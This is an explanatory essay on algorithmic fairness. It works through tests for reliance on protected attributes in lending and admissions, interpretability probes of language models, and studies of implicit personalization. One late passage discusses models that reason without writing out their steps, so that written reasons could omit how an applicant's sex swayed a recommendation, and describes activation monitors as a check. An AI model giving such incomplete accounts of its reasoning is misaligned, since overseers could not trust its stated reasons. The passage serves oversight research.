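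Their test on real applicants found a smaller effect. They used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so they simulated bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. When they corrected for this bias without using sex at the decision stage, 43 applicants lost their predicted places. Five of them were women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. The model would have admitted these women without the correction, which was meant to help women.

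The correction raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, which was as far as the method could go. Separate cut-offs could make the two rates almost equal, with accuracy less than 1% lower than under the blind method. In another data set, of 30,000 credit-card customers, the blind method reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% and slightly widened the gap between the sexes' rates. Lipton and colleagues caution that the software they tested uses approximations, so some of its failures may not be inherent in the approach.

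*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that, once people respond to incentives, these methods may worsen the injustice they are supposed to reduce. For example, if long hair improved people's chances of getting a job, women would have a reason to look more conventionally feminine, and those who declined would remain at a disadvantage.

Ana's lender has a version of the same problem. It infers sex from other data, so women whose records look like men's get no extra points. Someone who accepts Lipton and colleagues' argument could therefore criticise the lender for guessing Ana's sex when it could have asked her.

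### A theorem about causal fairness rules

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument about fairness rules that refer to causes and effects. They imagine a college with a limited number of places. Let D be its decision about an applicant, A the applicant's racial group, and Y(1) whether the applicant would graduate if admitted. One rule, counterfactual equalized odds, requires D to be independent of A given Y(1). This means the college must admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate, and likewise among those who would not.

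Conditional principal fairness is similar but also depends on whether applicants would graduate if the college rejected them, since they might study elsewhere. Path-specific fairness forbids race from affecting the decision through particular causal routes, such as the effect of unequal schooling on test scores. One form of it, counterfactual fairness, requires the decision to stay the same if the applicant's group were different.

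The theorem states that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these rules is strongly Pareto dominated. This means the college could adopt another policy, without exceeding its limit on places, that everyone in a certain set of people would strictly prefer. "Almost every" allows for exceptions, but a distribution chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

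Counterfactual equalized odds illustrates the intuition most simply. An efficient college sets a cut-off for each group, since otherwise it could swap an admitted applicant for a stronger one from the same group. If admission rates must be equal among applicants who would graduate, one group's cut-off determines the others, and the number of places determines them all. Admission rates among applicants who would not graduate will then match only by coincidence. To make them match, the college must give up its cut-offs and reject some strong applicants in favour of weaker ones.

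Path-specific fairness can be even more restrictive. Suppose that an applicant, had they been of another race, might have had any of the possible test scores. In its strictest form, the rule then requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had. The highest chance can equal that average only if every score gives the same chance, so the college has to hold a lottery.

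An example illustrates a drawback of using a lottery. Suppose 100 people, 50 of them from a disadvantaged group, apply for 50 places. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of graduating, and weak ones have a 30% chance. Thirty of the advantaged applicants and 20 of the disadvantaged applicants are strong.

| Policy | Disadvantaged students admitted | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 25 on average | 30 |
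| Admit 24 strong advantaged applicants, all 20 strong disadvantaged ones and 6 weak disadvantaged ones | 26 | 41.4 |

Anyone who wants more graduates and has nothing against diversity will prefer the second policy.

The theorem does make assumptions about preferences. Everyone in the set must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and must rank applicants from the same group in the same order. They can differ only in how they compare applicants from different groups. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' main example, the value of admitting someone is

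u(x) = (chance of graduating) + λ × (1 if from the disadvantaged group, otherwise 0)

where people may choose any λ of zero or more. This leaves out someone who would rather admit students who have overcome hardship than those most likely to graduate, and anyone who prefers less diversity.

The theorem also leaves out the applicants' interests. In the example, the 20 weak advantaged applicants go from an even chance of a place to no chance, and they would hardly prefer that. The theorem is therefore weaker than it may sound. Kaplow and Shavell considered the well-being of everybody a policy affects, whereas the theorem covers only people's preferences about what sort of class the college should admit.

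The theorem does not cover every causal rule. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), which has the same title as the 2018 paper, concludes only that both families of definitions it studies "typically" lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies.

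### What accuracy leaves out

Critics can accept all these results and still deny that being accurate about a group means respecting an individual. Loomis objected that courts should sentence people for what they have done, not for how similar people behave. The Wisconsin court partly agreed, saying that COMPAS could identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, and that a judge could not let a score determine a sentence. It quoted official guidance that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

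But financial records are group evidence too. A lender who treats Ana's savings as a sign that she will repay is relying on the fact that people with similar savings usually do. A critic therefore has to explain why sex is different. One explanation is that Ana's savings, unlike her sex, reflect how she has chosen to live. Another is that employers and lenders have long used sex as a reason to limit what women may do. The second explanation is a stronger objection to taking points from women than to giving them extra points.

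Taking sex into account also does not ensure that a score means the same for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu argued in 2025 that unless a tool is perfectly accurate, its scores can mean the same for men and women but not also for all the other groups they belong to. A twenty-point correction might be right for women on average but too large for young women and too small for older ones. A lender that corrected for sex but not age would then need a reason other than accuracy, because correcting for both would be more accurate.

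Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that a score can mean the same thing for every group and still be unfair. A lender could judge applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted at the same rate, a given score would mean the same risk for both groups, but the lender would still refuse many creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas.

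Another objection to Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem is that it assumes what is in dispute. It ranks policies by whom they admit, so two colleges that admit the same people count as equally good however they chose them. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that legal rules of fairness generally work as side constraints, which limit how people may pursue their aims and are not quantities to maximise. Such limits naturally make some aims harder to achieve. Giving Mary a trial before punishing her costs money and may not change the result, but few people would take that as a reason to skip it.

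The objection works better for some rules than for others. Someone who thinks a lender owes Ana a hearing can treat the hearing as a side constraint, but a lottery is harder to defend that way, especially to the disadvantaged applicants who would have got places under a different policy. The causal rules in the theorem also restrict only the decisions themselves. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) classes counterfactual fairness as distributive because it concerns predictions rather than the decision-making process. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that telling applicants how a college uses race, or letting them appeal, would lead to worse decisions.

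### Open and hidden use

Much of the argument for using protected attributes is about using them openly. Dwork and colleagues want a public measure of similarity. Lipton and colleagues think policymakers would find separate cut-offs for each group easier to assess than the settings of a model that equalises results indirectly. For example, a rule that women need three fewer years' experience than men is easy to question, whereas hardly anyone would think to ask how much a model favours long hair as a proxy for being a woman.

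Stating a purpose also helps because it gives people something to check. If the lender says the 20 points reflect repayment, a regulator can ask whether women who start at 590 repay as often as men who start at 610. If it says the points make up for women's past exclusion from credit, the regulator can ask how large that disadvantage was and why 20 points is the right remedy. A lender that hides the practice can change the number, or the reason for it, without having to justify the change to anyone.

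A process can be only partly open. Loomis knew that COMPAS took account of his sex, and he could check its record of his arrests and other history. He could not find out how it weighed these facts, because the developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court required reports containing the scores to warn judges about this secrecy. The warning helps a judge decide how far to trust a score, but it does not enable a defendant to show that his sex counted for too much.

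Disclosing the use of a protected attribute does not always make it acceptable. Most people would find it insulting if a form announced that the lender takes 20 points away from women. A lender that discloses this is not acting behind Ana's back, but she could still object that her sex should have no bearing on her loan.

Suppose Ana's application form asks for her sex, explains that women get 20 extra points because of their repayment record, and lets her leave the question blank. People who care mainly about accuracy should be satisfied if 20 points is about right. They might have accepted a secret addition too, but asking applicants their sex avoids wrong guesses. Ana needs only 10 points to reach 600, so she would still get her loan if the proper correction were half as large. Dwork and colleagues would probably also want someone other than the lender to approve the adjustment.

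The form would satisfy many people who think a lender owes applicants reasons and a say, though Ana's choice is not entirely free. If she leaves the question blank, she stays at 590 and the lender refuses her. Applicants face similar pressure to disclose their income, but few people doubt that a lender may ask about it. Someone who objects to judging individuals by their sex would still object to the form, because Ana's last 20 points come from other women's repayments.

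Ben also learns from the disclosure that he would have got the loan if he were a woman. The lender can reply that, on its evidence, he is a worse risk than Ana. Ben may answer that he has never missed a payment and that the lender is holding other men's defaults against him.

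## How to tell whether a system relies on a protected attribute

Ben learned about the 20 points from a form. If a lender discloses nothing, applicants and regulators have to find out for themselves, and the lender may not know either if its model learned from old records to rely on a protected attribute. The easiest tests cover only a system's inputs, while more demanding ones involve changing something and checking whether the result changes.

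### Looking at the inputs

The simplest test is whether the protected attribute is among the system's inputs. Bian and You list this standard as "fairness through unawareness", which a system meets if its designers leave out every protected attribute. Ana's lender meets it because its data have no column for sex, but it still infers her sex from the other columns.

The test also raises false alarms, because a model can have a protected attribute among its inputs and make little use of it. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang, Tang and Yao trained a neural network on records of COMPAS defendants, with race among the inputs. They were surprised to find that the network's decision process showed no clear bias towards either group.

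Another approach is to ask people which inputs are fair to use. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed three versions, which Bian and You write out formally. Let D be the people surveyed, S the set of features a system uses, and Dₛ the people who think feature s is fair to use. The basic version is the share of people who accept every feature:

PF(S) = |⋂ Dₛ| / |D|, taking the intersection over all s in S

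If including a feature makes the system more accurate, a more permissive version counts everyone who would accept the feature on that condition. A stricter version applies if the feature widens the disparity between groups, and counts only people who would accept the feature despite that.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people about a lender that uses income and shopping times. Everyone accepts income, but 40 accept shopping times, so the basic score is 0.40. If shopping times improve the predictions, and 65 people would accept them for that reason, the permissive score is 0.65. If shopping times also widen the gap between men and women, and 25 people would still accept them, the strict score is 0.25.

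Bian and You point out that people's judgements may change as they learn more, and may be prejudiced. Wang and colleagues add that surveys are expensive and may produce different results in different populations. People also judge the features one at a time, which is a more basic problem for Ana. Shopping times, phone settings and payment dates may each seem harmless, even though together they identify her as a woman.

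### Changing the attribute

A flip test changes the attribute, leaves everything else alone and runs the system again. If x is the rest of a person's data, a the protected attribute and ã its changed value, the share of people whose decision changes is

DR(f) = E[ 1 if f(x, a) ≠ f(x, ã), otherwise 0 ]

Bian and You call this discriminative risk. Ana's lender has no record of her sex, so the tester has to change the sex the system infers instead. The table adds a third applicant, Clara, whose finances alone earn her 640 points.

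| | System's guess | Score and decision | After changing the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Woman | 610, approved | 590, refused |
| Ben | Man | 595, refused | 615, approved |
| Clara | Woman | 660, approved | 640, approved |

The decision changes for two of the three, so the discriminative risk is 2/3. The lender used Clara's sex just as much as Ana's, but a test that compares only decisions misses this, so a tester should also compare scores.

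To run this test, the tester has to find the guess inside the system. The 2017 work on "proxy use" offers a way to search for it, but a large model may spread the guess over thousands of numbers, none of which means "woman" by itself. The tester could instead change Ana's raw data, for example by giving her a man's shopping times, but that may also change other things the model uses those data for.

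Counterfactual fairness asks a bigger question, which is what would have happened if Ana had been a man all along. It requires a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each variable depends on others and on unobserved background factors U. The tester estimates Ana's background factors from her actual data, sets her sex to male, and recalculates everything that depends on it. For a prediction Ŷ, the rule is

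P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

where Ŷ_{A←a′} is the prediction after setting the attribute A to a′.

Counterfactual fairness can give a different result from a flip test. Suppose that if Ana had been a man, she would have had no career break and her finances would have earned 605 points. The lender would have approved her without the 20 points, so the decision is the same in both worlds even though the lender used her sex. A lender that looks only at income and never guesses anyone's sex fails this test if being a woman lowered Ana's income. Counterfactual fairness covers every route from sex to the decision, including routes that many people would accept.

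Path-specific versions test only the routes that someone has judged objectionable. One of them, in Bian and You's list, rules out proxy discrimination by requiring

P(Ŷ | do(P = p), X = x) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′), X = x)

for all values p and p′ of a proxy P. The "do" means that the tester sets the proxy's value instead of merely observing it. If P is Ana's shopping times and X her finances, changing P must not change her score. These are the same kinds of rule that Nilforoshan and colleagues found costly to impose on decisions. As tests, their main weakness is that they need a correct causal model, and people who disagree about whether income is an acceptable route will disagree about the result.

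### Comparing explanations

Flip tests examine a model's outputs, while feature attribution tries to describe how the model arrives at them by giving each input a number for its contribution. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates how much the output changes when a feature's value becomes available to the model, averaged over the different sets of other features that might already be available.

Wang and colleagues use attributions to define procedural fairness. They start from the idea that similar people should go through similar decision processes. If Φ(x) represents the process for a person with features x, their rule for groups is

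d_Φ(Φ(x), Φ(x′)) ≈ 0 whenever dₓ(x, x′) ≈ 0

for every x in one group and x′ in the other. Here dₓ measures how different the people are, and d_Φ how different the processes are. An individual version applies the same rule to any two similar people, whatever their groups.

To test a model, Wang and colleagues pick 50 people at random from one group and pair each with the most similar person in the other group. They repeat this in the opposite direction, which gives 100 pairs. They calculate everyone's attributions and measure how far the two groups' attributions differ overall. They then shuffle the group labels many times (a permutation test) to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large. If that happens no more than 5% of the time, they class the model as procedurally unfair.

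Wang and colleagues tried the test on nine data sets, building one fair and one unfair model for each. The fair models used only features with a weak correlation to the protected attribute. In the unfair models, the attribute pushed decisions in opposite directions for the two groups. The test gave values near 0 for every unfair model and near 1 for the fair ones, except on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, where even the model built to be fair got rather low values. One likely reason is that they drew their pairs from a test set of only 200 people, too few to supply 100 close matches.

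These are extreme cases, so the experiment shows little about how well the test works on a model that relies only slightly on sex. The test also produces a p-value, which measures the evidence for a difference, not its size. With enough pairs, the test will flag a trivial difference as unfair, and with too few it may miss a serious one.

The test can also miss reliance that works through proxies, because it pairs people on all their data. It pairs Ana with the man whose data look most like hers. The lender's model would probably classify him as a woman too and give him the same 20 points, so the two explanations would match.

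### The same decision by different reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match people on their finances alone, so their other data can differ. They want to detect cases where a model makes the same decision about two similar people but bases it on different factors because of their groups. For instance, it might approve a man based on his credit score and income, but a woman with similar finances based on her employment history and collateral. Tests that compare approval rates cannot detect this difference.

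They sort people into four regimes by comparing each person with a match from the other group:

| Regime | Same decision? | Same reasoning? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "fully fair" | Yes | Yes | A lender that ignores sex |
| B, "hidden bias" | Yes | No | Clara, approved with 660, and a man approved with 640 |
| C, "outcome unfair" | No | Yes | Two people just either side of the cut-off |
| D, "severely unfair" | No | No | Ana, approved with 610, and a man refused with 590 |

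They do not create the match by changing a person's sex or race in the data, because the resulting person might hardly exist. Someone's ZIP code, for example, might be one where few people of the other race live. Instead they look for a real person in the other group who had the same true outcome, such as repaying, and whose finances are closest:

x̃ = the xᵢ that minimises ‖x_F − (xᵢ)_F‖, among people with aᵢ ≠ a and yᵢ = y

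F is the set of financial features, which the researchers put on a common scale. It excludes strong proxies for the protected attribute, such as ZIP code.

For the attributions, Popoola and Sheppard use integrated gradients. This method starts from a reference person, the baseline b, and moves in a straight line to the actual person x, adding up how much each feature changes the output along the way:

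IGⱼ(x; b) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at b + α(x − b)] dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), so if the reference person scores 560 and Ana scores 610, hers add up to 50.

The contribution attributed to income depends on the choice of reference person. Suppose the average income is $50,000 in one group and $55,000 in another, and an applicant from the first group earns $60,000 while one from the second earns $62,000. If each applicant is compared with their own group's average, income contributes in proportion to 10 for the first and 7 for the second, even if the model treats a dollar the same way for both. Popoola and Sheppard therefore compare both applicants with the average person who has the first applicant's group and outcome. The contributions are then in proportion to 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference in income.

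A different design, in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), explains one person's score twice, once against each group's average, and treats any difference between the explanations as a sign that the model's reasoning depends on group. But explanations relative to two different averages will usually differ even if the model ignores group.

With a shared baseline, the final step scales each person's list of attributions to length 1, so that only the proportions matter, and takes half the distance between the two lists. If θ is the angle between them, the score is

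Δ = ½ √(2(1 − cos θ))

The score is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they are exactly opposed. Popoola and Sheppard also train models to predict accurately and keep this score low, with a penalty for unequal error rates.

### Results on German Credit

They compared their method with six others on four data sets. The table gives the German Credit results for an ordinary model, three methods designed to make outcomes fairer, and their own method. The error-rate gap is the difference in approval rates between men and women, among either good risks or bad risks, whichever is larger. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a random good risk above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.

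| Method | People in regime B | Average score Δ | Error-rate gap | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 67.9% | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Adjusting the data before training | 90.7% | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Adjusting the cut-offs after training | 91.6% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Constraining error rates during training | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Popoola and Sheppard's method | 17.1% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

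The rise from 68% to about 90% happened mostly because the fairness methods moved people from one regime to another, not because they made the reasoning worse. The ordinary model also had about 24% of people in regime D, so roughly 92% had different reasoning, almost the same as under the three fairness methods. Those methods made decisions agree within pairs but left the explanations unchanged. Popoola and Sheppard describe this as turning visible bias into hidden bias.

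Calling the three methods outcome-fair also overstates their results on this data set. Only one reduced the error-rate gap, and only slightly. The method that adjusts the data ranked applicants barely better than chance, so its explanations describe a model that had learned almost nothing useful.

Popoola and Sheppard's own method has a related difficulty. When they trained a model only for accuracy and consistent explanations, the error-rate gap fell to exactly 0, which they read as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes fair outcomes. But a model that approves everyone also has no error-rate gap, since it treats everybody the same. About 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks, so such a model would have a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1, and an F1 score (a standard measure that combines the two) of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235. Popoola and Sheppard report an F1 of 0.8235 for their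 model. The match may be a coincidence, but approving everyone, or nearly everyone, would explain both numbers.

Sorting people into regimes also requires a cut-off, since two real people's explanations are hardly ever identical. Popoola and Sheppard don't state how low the score must be for two explanations to count as the same reasoning. Judging roughly from the averages, the cut-off may have been near 0.3. An average score of 0.36 went with 51% of people in regime B on real mortgage data, and an average of 0.29 went with 39% on artificial data. A stricter or looser cut-off could change the 67.9% and the 17.1% a great deal.

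### Testing the score on a model that ignores group

Whatever the cut-off, the regimes are informative only if the score reflects group membership. To check this by hand, suppose a model only adds two features, so f(x) = x₁ + x₂. A woman has the features (8, 6), and her match, a man, has (6, 8). Both score 14, and the model has no information about anyone's sex.

The attributions equal the feature values when the baseline is zero. Scaled to length 1, they are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so Δ is 0.14. The model does not rely on group at all, and Δ is above zero only because the two people got the same total from different strengths.

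Popoola and Sheppard actually use a group average as the baseline, which can make the problem much worse. If the average person is at (7, 7), the attributions become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are exact opposites, so the score is 1, the highest possible. Matching people more closely does not help, because (7.1, 6.9) and (6.9, 7.1) also give a score of 1.

Ana's lender does use sex, so it tests the opposite case. Suppose the average woman who repaid has finances worth 600 points and gets the 20 points for being a woman. Relative to her, Clara's finances contribute 40 points and her sex contributes 0. For a man with the same finances, the contributions are 40 and −20, and comparing her with him gives a score of 0.23. For a woman and a man whose finances are worth 700, the contributions are (100, 0) and (100, −20), and the score is only 0.10.

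| Case | Does the model use group? | Score Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding model, baseline (0, 0) | No | 0.14 |
| Adding model, baseline (7, 7) | No | 1.00 |
| Ana's lender, finances worth 640 | Yes | 0.23 |
| Ana's lender, finances worth 700 | Yes | 0.10 |

So a model that ignores group can score higher than one that adds points for being a woman. Popoola and Sheppard concede that a model that treats groups identically may still score above 0 because matched people differ. They say the quality of the match limits this effect, but the example with (7.1, 6.9) shows that it may not. They justify the shared baseline by arguing that any change in attributions beyond what the difference in inputs warrants reveals discrimination, but the score never subtracts the change that the inputs do warrant.

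Popoola and Sheppard's experiments suggest that this matters in practice. In the artificial data, the correct answers depended only on financial features, which were unrelated to group. An ordinary model predicted those answers almost perfectly, so using group could hardly have made it more accurate, yet the method placed 39% of people in regime B. In the German Credit data, the seven features they list for matching omit savings and credit history, which the data set also records. Two matched people could therefore get different explanations because one has more savings.

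Popoola and Sheppard write that different reasoning behind the same outcome constitutes disparate treatment under American lending law. However courts define that term, a score above 0 does not show that anyone's group made a difference. A useful comparison would match women with other women equally closely. If those pairs also averaged 0.56, the score would reflect ordinary differences between people. If they averaged much less, sex would be a more plausible explanation.

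A tester could also compare the weights a model gives each feature for different people, instead of comparing the contributions. The adding model would pass because it gives every feature a weight of 1 for everybody. Comparing weights would catch a lender that counts income more heavily for men than for women. It would miss Ana's lender, which adds a flat 20 points and otherwise treats everyone alike. A flip test catches that lender, so using both methods is better than using either alone.

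In a survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, are themselves more cautious about what explanations can prove. They state the ideal as

P(E(X) ∈ B | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ B | X_rel = x, A = b)

for every set B of possible explanations E. That is, among people with the same relevant features, explanations should not vary with group. But they argue that explanations produced after training cannot certify that a model meets a standard of this kind. Whether group makes a difference is a causal question, which observed data cannot answer without causal assumptions. Designers can also build a discriminatory model that yields innocent-looking explanations under SHAP and similar methods.

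### Corrections that disturb the rest of a process

If a test finds reliance, retraining the model until it passes may also change parts of the process that nobody objected to. Tang and colleagues call this disguised procedural unfairness in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*.

They illustrate it with a simple linear model of five variables. For a lender, these could be sex (A), marital status (M), hours of paid work (L), age (C) and the final score (Y). Suppose the objectionable routes are the direct one from sex to the score and those that pass through marital status. If θ_AM is the effect of sex on marital status, and so on, the total effect along these routes is

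PSE = θ_AY + θ_AM (θ_MY + θ_ML θ_LY)

The effect of a route is the product of the effects along it. A fairness rule may require the total effect across routes, or parts of it, to be 0, and a model can satisfy such a rule in odd ways. Suppose being married adds 2 points to an applicant's score through working hours. The model can cancel this by subtracting 2 points for being married. The total is then 0, but married applicants face a penalty that exists only to offset the points from working hours.

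Tang and colleagues fitted their example under two published rules with the same aim. C does not depend on A, and nobody had called it unfair, but the weight on C still moved away from its true value, by different amounts depending on the rule and the solution. They object that there is no obvious reason to prefer one of these changes to another, and no guarantee that a part of the process remains acceptable after an arbitrary change.

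How strong this objection is depends on why the original weights were acceptable. Suppose a lender counts age only because it helps predict repayment. Once the lender stops using sex, a different weight on age may predict better, and that is a reason to change it. An unannounced change is harder to defend if the lender had told applicants how much age would count, or if a regulator had approved the weight.

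In Tang and colleagues' own remedy, the designer first trains the model without any fairness constraint and then leaves the fitted weights unchanged. When the model scores someone, it receives a fixed value, called a reference point, along each objectionable link, and the person's real data everywhere else. The designer chooses the reference points that give the least advantaged people the best predicted outcomes on average, an idea taken from Rawls.

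In Ana's case, the objectionable link runs from inferred sex to the score. If the least advantaged people are women, treating everybody as a woman along that link gives them the best result. Ana still gets 610 and Ben gets 615, so the lender approves both. When Tang and colleagues applied the method to American census data on income, their reference points similarly treated everyone as female along the link from sex to income, and as married along the link from marital status to income.

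This removes the difference in treatment without taking Ana's loan away. But if the lender's records are right, Ben is a greater risk than Ana, and the method gives him points that his group's repayments do not support, so someone has to bear the extra risk. The method also requires a causal model and a decision about which causal links are objectionable, so it cannot settle a dispute over whether using sex as evidence was wrong.

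### What researchers can see inside a large model

All these methods are easiest to apply to a table of features. A large language model takes text as input, and a name, a pronoun or the general subject of a letter may reveal a person's sex. One way to test such a model is to change those details and compare the answers. Another is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the answer.

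The usual tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to predict an attribute, such as a person's sex, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple program can read. But the model may never use it. The text may contain words that reveal the person's sex, and the model may encode that information along with everything else it has read.

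Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, predicts the survey answers of Americans in 169 groups, such as young Democrats or Asian Hindus. In parts of the model, activations were similar for groups that gave similar answers in real surveys, with correlations of up to 0.63 after correcting for the search of more than a thousand locations. A probe on one small component, with 128 numbers, came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did.

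The model made little use of this information. Replacing a group's entire description in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani also used activation patching, which copies activations from one group's prompt into another's, to see which parts of the model affected its answers. The effect was clearest for one of the kinds of group that the model represented least faithfully. For the kind it represented best, no single layer had an effect that remained significant after statistical correction.

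These results concern survey answers from a small model, and a lending system might use the information it has about people more or less than this model did. A weak average effect can also decide the outcome for someone near a cut-off. Ana's 20 points are only about 3% of her score, but she would have no loan without them.

Researchers are getting better at reading activations, although they have lowered their ambitions for explaining whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly to explain fully how a model works but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

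One newer tool translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences, and Anthropic has trained Claude to do this for its own activations. Another reads out the concepts that a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe it in *Circuits Updates* as an early result, and in their tests it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

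Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If a model like this assessed Ana's application, its written reasons might mention only her savings and debts, even if her sex had affected its recommendation. Lindsey writes that worry about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

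In Ana's case, these tools would be most useful for finding something to test. If a readout of the model's activations showed the concept "woman" while it was assessing her, a researcher could suppress or replace that concept and run the assessment again. This applies the flip test to the model's guess about her sex. If the recommendation changed from approve to refuse, that would be good evidence that the model had relied on her sex, provided the intervention had not disrupted anything else. If the recommendation stayed the same, the model might still have used her sex through a route the researcher had not found.

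## Language models that infer who a person is

A lender's language model may infer an applicant's sex from what they write, even if the lender didn't design it to. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from cues in the text and tailoring the answer to that background. In the paper's example, the American spelling in "What color is a football?" suggests an American user, so the best answer is "brown". Someone who writes "colour" probably has a black and white ball in mind.

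Few people would object to a better answer about footballs, but researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in advice about colleges, salaries and health, and in decisions about jobs and loans. In many of these tests, people from groups that have usually suffered discrimination seem to do better.

### Testing with paired prompts

Jin and colleagues describe the process with a causal graph. The user's text X carries a meaning S, such as a question about a ball, and cues to a background B. Both S and B can affect the response Y. The model personalizes implicitly if there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which

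P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

Changing only the background that the model infers, B, changes how likely it is to give each answer. Jin and colleagues thought the methods of the time could not find B inside a large model and set it directly, so they instead rewrote a prompt from one group's style into another's, trying to keep the meaning, and compared the responses to the two versions.

In one case study, Jin and colleagues put 1,650 questions to seven models in both American and British wording. Each model's paired answers had an average similarity between 0.83 and 0.85, where 1 means identical, and they concluded that every model adapted to the user's culture. They describe GPT-4 as adapting most, but its similarity of 0.85 was the joint highest, which suggests that it adapted least. Any rewording can also change a model's answer, so the differences don't prove that the models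 had inferred a nationality.

In another test, the user stated a belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked a question on a different subject, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4's accuracy on the questions was about 89% when the stated belief was true and 7 percentage points lower when it was false.

In the third case study, on essays, Jin and colleagues expected any personalization to hurt disadvantaged students. They collected 518 essay prompts from standardised English tests, and GPT-4 rewrote each in African American English and in the English of a second-language learner. The models then wrote essays in response, and an automated scorer graded them. A positive number below means these essays had a better average grade than essays written for the same prompts in standard English.

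| Model | African American English | Second-language English | Any of three p-values below 0.017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.25 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.14 | +0.11 | Yes |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.30 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.05 | −0.08 | No |
| Vicuna 13B | −0.24 | −0.21 | Yes |
| Vicuna 7B | −0.25 | −0.18 | Yes |
| Alpaca | +0.79 | −0.32 | Yes |

The paper's results show that GPT-4 and Alpaca wrote better essays for prompts in African American English. The signs are easy to misread because the appendix gives the same results but subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

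Jin and colleagues compare each pair of styles and say that a model shows implicit personalization if any of the three p-values is below 0.017, which is 0.05 divided by three. Six of the seven models meet that condition, but the paper marks only Alpaca and concludes that the others showed no disparity. Marking only Alpaca would fit a stricter rule that all three p-values must be below 0.017, but only if Alpaca's reported p-value of 0.02 was rounded up from just under that threshold. Under the stated rule, two models favoured African American English over standard English and three did the reverse.

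Even the favourable results may not be due to an inference about the user. In the published example, the two prompts gave the model slightly different tasks. The standard prompt includes a request for the writer to give specific reasons, while the version in African American English ends with "Why you say that?"

### Recommendations that follow the user's race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues studied advice that people might ask a chatbot for. They generated about 120,000 requests and sent them to seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Each request asked for recommendations of five American universities, or of five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others used a dialect, mentioned an activity or organisation that people associate with one racial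 group, or stated the user's race in a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black."

In the main example, a chatbot gives a student who reveals nothing a list of prestigious universities that historically admitted mostly white students. A student who says they are Black gets a list of historically Black colleges. A third student mentions only volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The chatbot steers this student towards historically Black colleges too, although the student neither stated a race nor asked the chatbot to consider one.

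To measure the effect, Kantharuban and colleagues used government statistics to work out what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group. These are GPT-4o's averages for Black users:

| Cue in the request | Black share of recommended universities | Black share of recommended neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Dialect only | 9.5% | 12.5% |
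| Associated activity or organisation | 14.0% | 19.7% |
| Stated race | 27.6% | 34.1% |

Dialect alone barely changed the lists in most of the models. It suggests a student's race without revealing their interests, whereas volunteering also reveals what they care about. A white student who gives up weekends to work with a Black community organisation might be pleased to hear about Howard University. In the volunteering example, the models may therefore have been responding partly to the student's interests. Researchers could test this by having the student mention the volunteering and also say that they are white.

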